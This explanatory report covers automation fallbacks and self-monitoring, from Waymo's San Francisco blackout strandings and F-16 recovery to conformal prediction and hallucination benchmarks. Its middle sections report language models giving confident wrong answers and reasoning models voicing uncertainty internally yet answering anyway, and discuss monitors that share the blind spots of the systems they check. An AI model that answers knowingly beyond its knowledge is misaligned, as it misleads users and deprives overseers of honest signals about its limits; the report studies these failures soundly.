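The problem also suits a fallback unusually well. The terrain is fixed, one maneuver works in nearly every case, and the sky above the aircraft is almost always empty. But the system can't help an F-16 that has lost its engine near the ground, and a terrain map won't show another aircraft in the way. Each F-16 also carries its own system, so one recovery doesn't use up anything another pilot might need.

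### Where can a driverless car stop?

Driverless cars usually fall back by stopping. Whether that is safe depends on where they stop, because they don't have the empty space around them that aircraft have in flight.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines an automated vehicle's operational design domain as the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it is designed to operate. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that reaches the edge of its domain should bring itself to a minimal risk condition if nobody on board can take over.

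A driverless car can stop safely in a parking space on a quiet street, but not in a freeway lane, where traffic may be approaching at 70 miles per hour. A railroad crossing is even worse. On November 17, 2026, a car belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that the car reversed through a gate arm to get clear. Breaking the gate was much better than staying on the tracks.

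The definition of a minimal risk condition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car stopped in a narrow street with its hazard lights on may satisfy it while blocking a fire engine. This became a practical problem in San Francisco in December 2025.

### December 20, 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless passenger services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

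Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would send remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

Waymo's filing and the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the city's fire, police and emergency departments, give the sequence:

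| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
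| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire unit, and are still on hold 10 minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Suspending the service stopped new rides, but cars already stuck in the streets still needed a tow or an answer from remote staff, and some were blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as independent.

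It is also unclear who decided that Waymo should stop. Waymo attributed the decision to street conditions. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarizing a Fast Company investigation, says Waymo stopped after Mayor Daniel Lurie texted its co-chief executive to demand it. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) dates one of his texts, about the blocked fire unit, to 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension.

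### Checking the numbers

Fast Company drew on hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. It correctly reported nearly 1,600 stops lasting two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand.

Waymo reported 1,593 stops in its filing. It said that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of them and that people retrieved it after the rest, which means at most 63 retrievals. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, so if both are right, there were exactly 63.

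The same SFCTA page reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Each car stopped about twice on average.

The state also defines a stop broadly, as any halt of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo says its total includes delays from ordinary congestion and other drivers' behavior, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. So 1,593 probably overstates the trouble at dark signals. But the count doesn't measure how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove off would be included in the successful 96 percent.

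City records are also incomplete, because dispatchers and firefighters had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

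Waymo told the commission that its cars had recognized the dead signals in "the vast majority of situations", and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address. The first claim may well be true, but it doesn't support the second, because it describes how well the cars drove, and the worst delays arose when they waited for help.

### When everyone asks at once

The confirmation requests were a sensible fallback for a single car. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. They became a problem because hundreds of cars shared the same staff.

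Suppose a fleet has $N$ cars, each moving car sends $r$ requests an hour, and the remote staff can answer at most $m$ requests an hour. A waiting car can't send another request, so the backlog grows until the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. If $W$ is the number of cars waiting, that happens when $r(N - W) = m$, or:

$$W = N - \frac{m}{r}$$

The formula applies once demand exceeds capacity, and the average wait is then $W/m$ hours. Waymo has not published its staffing, so the numbers here are invented. A fleet of 800 cars has 12 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 1,440 requests an hour.

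| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 7 | About half a minute |
| 2 | 80 | Over 3 minutes |
| 4 | 440 | 18 minutes |

On an ordinary day, the staff are busy a little more than half the time, so there seem to be plenty of them. When requests quadruple, more than half the fleet is stopped. This is saturation, and as with the autopilot on Flight 006, there is little sign of it until the spare capacity is gone.

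Growing the fleet has the same effect. If the company doubles it to 1,600 cars without hiring anyone, 160 cars will be waiting even on an ordinary day. Waymo acknowledged something like this when it said it was refining its early protocols to match its current scale. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA. That ratio would be strong evidence of how much reserve the company has.

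A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. In a blackout, many cars need help at once, just as ice crystals affected all three Pitot probes on Flight 447 at once. The San Francisco blackout also affected several layers of support at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and Waymo's own facilities lost power.

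The next layer was a staffed hotline that Waymo runs for first responders. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. 911 operators were already handling about 40 percent more calls than usual that evening, so Waymo's shortage of capacity reduced the city's capacity too. The hotline had also failed earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Waymo addressed that problem only after a text from the mayor.

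### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so managers could respond sooner. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, it described better training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems.

In the model, marking a blackout lowers $r$. If it brings the rate back from four requests an hour to one, the backlog disappears without new hires. Marking works well for blackouts but does nothing for cars that need help for other reasons. Raising $m$ would help with many more kinds of problems. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its operational capacity.

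The next mass stranding, which had a different cause, came after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park at the northern tip of San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed the congestion, which presumably trapped human drivers too. But the dead batteries show that a car can wait in a jam only as long as its charge lasts. Many cars in the same jam may also run low at around the same time.

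On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. One Waymo car blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

That was an improvement on December. Reducing the fleet is graceful degradation applied to a whole service. In the formula, each car sent home before a backlog forms means one fewer car waiting in it. Press reports from the day describe a handful of stuck cars, but they are not a full count and can't be compared directly with the 63 retrievals in December. A storm also gives days of warning, unlike a substation fire.

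Flooding had already forced Waymo to choose between two kinds of error: stopping unnecessarily, which holds up traffic, and driving into the water, which may endanger passengers. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update after one of its cars had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. More cautious software will probably lead to more blocked streets until the cars get better at judging depth.

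### Freeways

Stopping to wait for advice makes much less sense on a freeway. In an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said that communication delays become a big issue at 70 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers about 100 feet per second, so it may reach a hazard before a remote worker has seen the image from the car.

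On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on U.S. 101 in California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that similar incidents occurred on May 18 and that nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone case.

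In effect, the regulator removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain. This fallback is crude, but it doesn't depend on a remote worker answering in time. It was also necessary because the cars' own fallback apparently never started. Hawkins said that one car rolled into the construction site without braking. More remote staff wouldn't have helped if the car never sent a request.

### The fallback has an envelope too

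Every fallback has its own competence envelope. Emergency braking needs enough grip, the F-16's recovery needs enough height, and a remote help desk needs enough staff and a working phone network. The conditions that push a machine outside its envelope may also push the fallback outside its own. When a whole fleet shares one fallback, the cars' combined requests can overload it even if each request is routine.

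San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans with fleet size and test them in exercises with the city. This is reasonable, since the problem is one of scale. In the invented example, a fleet that sends four requests per car per hour would need at least 27 remote staff instead of 12, and a company could discover the shortfall in a drill.

More staff would not be enough if an earthquake knocked out the phone network completely, because $m$ would be zero and every car that needed an answer would eventually be waiting for one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators would be "derelict" not to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. That proof should include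 a test with the remote connection switched off, to see whether the cars can get out of the way by themselves.

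## Can automation detect and signal its own limits?

A fallback starts only if something triggers it, and nothing apparently did when a driverless Waymo car rolled into a freeway construction zone.

To hand over control safely, automation has to detect faults in its own parts, detect that conditions have left its competence envelope, and alert a person early enough to act. Engineers have had the most success with internal faults, because they know how a healthy part behaves. A computer can compare three sensors, test its own memory or check that a valve moved on command. Leaving the envelope is harder to detect, because every part may be healthy. Comair 3272's autopilot may have been working as designed while ice changed how the plane flew. Detection also doesn't help if no one is alerted, as with the disabled sensor alert on most 737 MAXs.

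### An alarm based on reserve

Eraslan and colleagues tested whether their formula for capacity for maneuver, which measures how much of an actuator's travel is left, could be used to signal when a pilot should take over. Participants used a laptop and joystick to try to keep a blue ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving orange circle. An autopilot controlled the ball until the researchers abruptly changed how the simulated aircraft responded and added a 0.2-second delay. A tone then signaled the participant to take over.

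The researchers timed one of the tones with a rule based on the reserve. Let $\dot{c}$ be the rate at which the reserve is changing, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of that rate in earlier simulations. The rule calculates:

$$F = \frac{\dot{c} - \mu}{3\sigma}$$

The alert triggers when a smoothed version of $F$ reaches 1 or −1, meaning the reserve is changing about three standard deviations faster or slower than usual. Fifteen people, including one pilot, tried this alert, an immediate one and a late one. In the table, roughness is the tracking error in the ten seconds after the change minus the error in the ten seconds before it, and the reserve is relative to a target.

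| Condition | Alert delay | Tracking error | Roughness | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | No alert | 478 | Not given | 8.92 |
| Immediate alert | 0 s | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| Reserve-based alert | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |
| Late alert | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |

The error was 27 percent lower with the reserve-based alert than with the autopilot alone. It was also slightly lower than with the immediate alert, but the standard errors were about 15, so the two alerts were effectively equal. That is a good result for the rule, because only experimenters who knew exactly when the fault would start could give the immediate alert.

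A second scenario, with a milder fault, had only three participants, too few to draw conclusions from. The reserve-based alert again gave the lowest average error, but the handover was no smoother than with the other alerts.

The last column of the table shows that the failing autopilot had the largest reserve, because it was not using the controls effectively. An alarm set to sound when the reserve ran low would therefore have missed the worst performance in the experiment. A rule based on how fast the reserve changes avoids this problem but could miss a hazard that develops slowly, such as ice that uses up the reserve no faster than an ordinary turn does.

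Participants reacted in about one second on average, but they were waiting for a tone and knew what it meant. The Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS is a better guide to how long a surprised pilot might need.

In another experiment, ten of the same people let the autopilot fly a simulated F-16 and adjusted its settings. Two failures cut the effectiveness of the control surfaces to 20 percent and then 15 percent of normal. Participants watched a graph of the reserve and used a lever to enter a number from 1 to 20. A higher number made the autopilot hold more in reserve and follow its commands less closely. The program also normally gave the autopilot an estimate of the damage. When the researchers replayed the participants' settings without that estimate, the reserve was still 1.16 times the target, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots without human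 help.

This comparison favored the human participants, who had practiced with the best setting for each level of damage. A sound and a colored line also alerted them to each failure. One of the autopilots in the comparison used the same kind of setting but fixed it at 50, far outside the range the participants could choose. The experiment shows that trained people can use a display of reserve, but not that they do better than an autopilot with a sensible fixed setting. Eraslan and colleagues described their results as a first step and called for larger studies with experienced pilots and realistic simulators.

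### A changing estimate of confidence

A system that gives advice can signal its limits by displaying how confident it is. In a 2006 study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. The pilots who saw this extra information had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

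Slides published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, describe the benefit as better trust calibration, meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its reliability warrants. McGuirl and Sarter's display was always on, but the slides cite a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada to support showing such cues only when someone's trust needs correcting. A permanent display is easy to overlook, as the captain of China Airlines 006 overlooked his attitude indicator. Occasional cues are easier to notice, but the system must also detect when a person's trust is wrong.

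Neither kind of display helps if the aid reports the wrong ice conditions with high confidence. In an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, accurate information improved their handling of the aircraft, but inaccurate information made it worse than it was with no aid. The harm was greatest when the aid displayed instructions instead of information about the ice.

### When 90 percent means 45 percent

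A learned system, such as a neural network that recognizes objects in images, usually gives each answer a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = t) = t$$

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a weather forecaster to explain calibration in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days.

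Calibration is an average, so it can hide a sharp drop in accuracy, just as the dispatch firm's success rate did. Suppose a car's camera system gives every pedestrian it detects a score of 90 percent, and its detections are correct 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 45 percent of the time in fog. If 90 percent of the test cases come from clear days and the rest from foggy ones, the detections are correct 90 percent of the time overall, and the score is perfectly calibrated. In a foggy week, the system still gives a score of 90 percent but is wrong more often than it is right.

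This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such a shift by checking whether an input resembles the training data. For example, a detector might measure how far a new image is from the training images in the network's internal representation.

A system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still make mistakes on one that looks familiar. A car that brakes for buses will probably brake for a purple one, even if it has never encountered that color. If a hospital starts recording weights in pounds instead of kilograms, its dosing program may receive ordinary-looking numbers and calculate the wrong doses. Detectors can also be badly wrong about what is familiar. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles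 assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can also be false. A detector might catch 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag 5 percent of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs will produce about 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Someone who has just checked 50 false alarms in a row may well ignore the next alarm.

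Selective prediction lets a system decline to answer when its confidence is too low. The best cutoff depends on the cost of a mistake. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and an error costs $L$ points. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if:

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for an error is 3 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. If the penalty is 9 points, the cutoff is 90 percent. But this rule works only if the system's estimate of that likelihood is trustworthy. With a 75 percent cutoff, the camera would accept all its detections in fog.

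### A guarantee and its condition

Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed conformal prediction, which gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one. The range or set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 80 percent. The guarantee holds even if the underlying model is poor, although a poor model produces wide ranges.

The method needs $n$ calibration examples that the model was not trained on. An engineer measures the model's error on each of them, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $k$, where:

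$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. The range $C(X)$ for a new case $X$ extends that far on either side of the model's prediction. If $Y$ is the true answer, then:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose a car predicts its stopping distance, and its errors on nine test stops were 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1 meters. For 80 percent coverage, $k$ is 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 2.6 meters. If the car predicts a stop of 40 meters, the range is 37.4 to 42.6 meters. For 95 percent coverage, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so no finite range is possible. The engineer would need at least 19 test stops.

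The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked, so it has at least an 80 percent chance of being among the eight smallest.

Now suppose all nine stops were on dry roads and the tenth is on ice, where the car needs 70 meters. The icy stop isn't exchangeable with the dry ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. But the range is still 37.4 to 42.6 meters, because the calculation doesn't include a check for exchangeability.

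An engineer who knows how conditions have changed can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new ones, but this doesn't help if the new conditions include ice and none of the examples do. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the ranges after each miss and narrowing them after each success. Their method achieves the chosen coverage in the long run even if the data keep changing, but it needs the true answer after each prediction, and it adapts only after it has started missing. It therefore suits a weather service that can accept a few bad forecasts while its ranges widen, but not a car approaching a parked truck, where one bad estimate can cause a crash.

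Even when the condition holds, the coverage is an average over all cases. If 80 percent of the stops are on dry roads and 20 percent on wet ones, a method could cover every dry stop and no wet stops and still meet its 80 percent target.

### Why language models guess

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can signal a limit by answering "I don't know". Often it produces a plausible falsehood instead, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

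They blamed the problem's persistence largely on scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. This makes $L$ zero in the formula for selective prediction, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Developers use these benchmarks to choose between models, so they can end up choosing a model that guesses over one that abstains when it is unsure.

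In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced correct answers from 49 to 42 percent. Its score, calculated as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means that wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors.

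The researchers proposed "open rubrics", which state the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75 percent.

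This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution. It doesn't show how much hallucination would disappear if benchmarks changed, because the experiment didn't include training a model under the new scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rightly describes evaluations as an incentive, not a direct cause.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how training affects abstention, or declining to answer. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. One was how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. In a separate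 series of training checkpoints, abstention got worse after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. In these cases the models partly detected their limits but did not signal them to the user. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, which also suggests that the models had some unused ability to do so.

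AbstentionBench used another language model to judge the answers, and that model's verdicts matched human labels in only 88 percent of a sample. The tested models are also old now, and newer ones are much better at declining to answer.

### Current models

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones for a score between −100 and 100. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

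Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but its score implies that it answers about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. When Carbon did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 11 percent of the time. That rate and its score imply that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the rest.

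Fable 5.1 is better than Carbon if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one, and worse if it is more.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model can detect its limits, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. The lowest rate on the older leaderboard was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most questions.

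*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a more direct test of whether models recognize their limits. The researchers gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The share of names that a model classified anyway ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano to 92 percent for a small Llama model. Because every name was fake, a model that always answered "NA" would have earned a perfect score. But the range shows that buyers can't assume all language models abstain about equally well.

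### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor, like a fallback, has its own competence envelope. Flight 447's stall warning stopped during the stall, and a conformal range stops being reliable when the data change. Another monitor could watch for these failures, but each added monitor would have limits too.

This objection rules out a complete solution, but an imperfect monitor can still be useful. Suppose a controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 percent of those failures. Undetected failures then happen on one trip in 100,000. The monitor helps much less if it shares a blind spot with the controller. If a tenth of the failures fall in that blind spot, and the monitor misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, undetected failures happen about once in 9,200 trips. Improving the monitor outside the blind spot can't get the rate below one in 10,000.

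The monitor's independence can therefore matter more than its overall accuracy. The consistency check on GPT-5 used the same model three times, so it could catch answers that varied but not a mistake the model made every time. Fourteen percent of the answers were still wrong. Looking up a birthday in a public register would be a better check, because the register contains information that the model may lack.

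Monitoring a system can also be easier than doing the system's job. The Simplex monitor only has to calculate whether the simple controller could still recover, not how the complex one works. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has stopped sending a regular signal, uses even less information about what the computer is doing. Because these monitors check so little, engineers have a realistic chance of finding out where they fail, but the monitors miss any problem outside those checks. For example, a watchdog timer won't detect that a program is steering toward a truck if the program still sends its signal on time.

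A simple monitor is harder to build for a system whose job is open-ended. Engineers can specify how close a car may get to a truck, but nobody has an equally short test for whether a legal memo is sound. The monitor may then need nearly as much knowledge as the system it checks, and may have learned it from the same sources.

Designers can at least make a monitor's failure visible. A message that the stall warning was unavailable would have shown Flight 447's crew not to take its silence as a sign that the plane wasn't stalled, although they were already struggling with the messages they had.

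## How do people cover for automation's shortfalls unnoticed?

When automation doesn't signal a limit, the people who work with it often find the shortfall and make up for it themselves. They may use a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the work done despite the shortfall. If the workaround succeeds, the results stay good and nobody else has much reason to look for a problem.

Suppose a company's software prepares 1,000 invoices a day and gets 50 of them wrong. Two clerks find and fix the mistakes at six minutes each, which takes five of the 16 hours they work between them. Customers never receive a wrong invoice, so the manager concludes that the software is nearly perfect and moves one clerk to another department. The remaining clerk still has time to fix all 50. Then a large customer changes its order form, and the software starts making 150 mistakes a day. Two clerks could have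 fixed them all in 15 of their 16 hours, but one clerk can fix only 80, so 70 wrong invoices go out each day.

If $E$ is the number of mistakes the software makes and $C$ is the number people can fix, the number that customers see is:

$$V = \max(0,\ E - C)$$

As long as $E$ is below $C$, $V$ is zero, whether the software makes 5 mistakes or 50. A manager who watches only $V$ can't tell how many mistakes the software is making, just as a crew that watches only the bank angle can't tell how much of its reserve the autopilot has used.

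### Fluency and stretching

Woods's law of fluency, as worded in slides for one of his lectures, is that well-adapted work "hides the difficulty of the demands resolved and the dilemmas balanced". The clerks' skill makes the job look easy, so the manager underestimates how hard it is.

The law of stretched systems explains why the spare time disappears. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, wrote that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and that people use any improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. He quoted a review of military equipment in the Gulf War, which found that much of it was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but leaders used it to demand more from the operators. Hoffman and Woods (2005) gave the example of someone overwhelmed by email who might wish for good voice recognition. Everyone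 else would get it too, and the faster replies would soon bring back the overload.

Hoffman and Woods call such statements scientific laws, which seems too strong. The law is difficult to refute because a defender can say that any system with slack hasn't been stretched yet. Woods's slides also describe fire commanders who hold crews in reserve. The law is more convincing as a tendency in organizations under pressure to produce more, the condition Woods attached to it in 2002.

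### A new monitor in the operating room

In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied anesthesia staff as they started using a computerized patient monitor that combined many functions. They followed its use in 22 heart and chest operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine.

The monitor created extra mental and physical work, which tended to come at the busiest times. Cook and Woods considered this the characteristic feature of "clumsy automation". The staff responded by adapting the computer (system tailoring) and their own behavior (task tailoring). For example, an anesthesiologist might set the screen layout before surgery so that nobody has to search through menus later, or finish a computer task early to keep a critical few minutes free.

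Cook and Woods could see the adjustments because the staff were still working them out. Someone who visited after they had become routine might have seen only a doctor glancing at a tidy screen. The study is good evidence of how people adapt, but 22 operations are too few to establish whether the monitor made surgery safer or more dangerous.

### Bar codes at the bedside

Hospitals use bar codes to check that each patient gets the right drug and dose at the right time. A nurse scans the patient's wristband to bring up the drugs that are due, then scans each package. If a package doesn't match the order, the computer displays an alert.

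Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, studied a bar-coding system in US veterans' hospitals. One observer spent 21 hours with seven nurses at one hospital before the system arrived, and 60 hours with 26 nurses at three hospitals afterward. The team analyzed 67 episodes and identified five side effects, including confusion when the software removed drugs from the list, and worse coordination between nurses and doctors.

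Every nurse in the study typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. Some wristbands scanned badly, and the nurses thought typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room. They also didn't want to wake patients. Several preferred to prepare drugs away from the patient because interruptions made it harder to spot a wrong order, so they skipped the scan partly to protect another safety check.

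The software removed some intravenous drugs from the list if they were several hours late. In the cases the observer saw, nurses realized that the patient still needed the drug and gave it. Pharmacists also compensated for the software. Before the new system, when a doctor ordered a drug in gradually decreasing doses, a pharmacist could approve the order and pass on a note in less than a minute. With the new system, the observer watched one spend 17 minutes turning such an order into 14 separate ones that nurses could scan. A manager who saw only the finished orders would not know about the extra work.

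Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings, taking part in a formal analysis of possible failures and examining computer logs. They found 15 types of workaround, which they divided into skipped steps, steps in the wrong order and unauthorized steps. For example, some nurses carried several patients' drugs at once, or scanned one package twice instead of scanning two.

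They also listed 31 probable causes. Twelve were organizational, such as poor training or a pharmacy that sent the wrong size of tablet, and 11 involved the technology. The rest came from the task, the patient or the surroundings. Some labels reminding staff to scan the bar code covered it.

The logs, from four of the hospitals in December 2005, record how often nurses documented giving a drug without a confirming scan:

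| | Checks of the drug | Checks of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 307,698 | 142,203 |
| Overrides with a codable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |
| Override rate | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Most common reason | Scanning failed, cause unspecified (24,620) | Wristband missing or unreadable (3,631) |

Nurses overrode the drug check more than 1,000 times a day. About three-quarters of the override entries don't show whether the package, the scanner or something else was at fault.

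The override rate is an unreliable measure of workarounds because it may include sensible responses to a broken scanner and it misses workarounds that leave a perfect record. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes to doorjambs, carts and their own belt rings. When a nurse scanned one of these, the computer recorded a successful check of a patient who might have been in another room.

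The system also caught people's mistakes. Over a year, staff at the four hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts about the wrong drug or patient. Patterson said in Relias Media's *Medication bar codes can work but problems persist* that her team considered the veterans' system successful in general. The evidence supports fixing bar-code systems more than abandoning them. But Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a study from that year that found the problems were still widespread.

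### Repairs that cause trouble

One of Patterson's episodes shows how one act can solve a problem and create another. A nurse was caring for a new patient with chest pain and expected the doctor to order heart drugs. The drugs weren't on the bar-code screen because a pharmacist had not yet approved them, but the nurse found them in the separate ordering system. He took one from another patient's drawer and gave it immediately.

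The nurse probably reduced the danger to the patient's heart. But he couldn't record the dose until the drug appeared on his screen, and when he scanned it several hours later, the computer recorded the time of the scan as the time of the dose. Correcting it took many confusing steps, so he left it. Before he made the entry, a colleague could have given the drug again. Afterward, a nurse on the next shift could have delayed the next dose because of the false time. He had also bypassed the pharmacist's check for allergies and interactions.

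Many of the workarounds at the bedside involve a similar trade:

| What the nurse does | What it solves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Types in a patient's number | The patient can sleep | The computer checks the drugs for the wrong person |
| Leaves the cart plugged in outside the room | The computer keeps its power | The nurse can't see an alert at the bedside |
| Mutes the alarm | The ward stays quiet | Nobody hears a warning |

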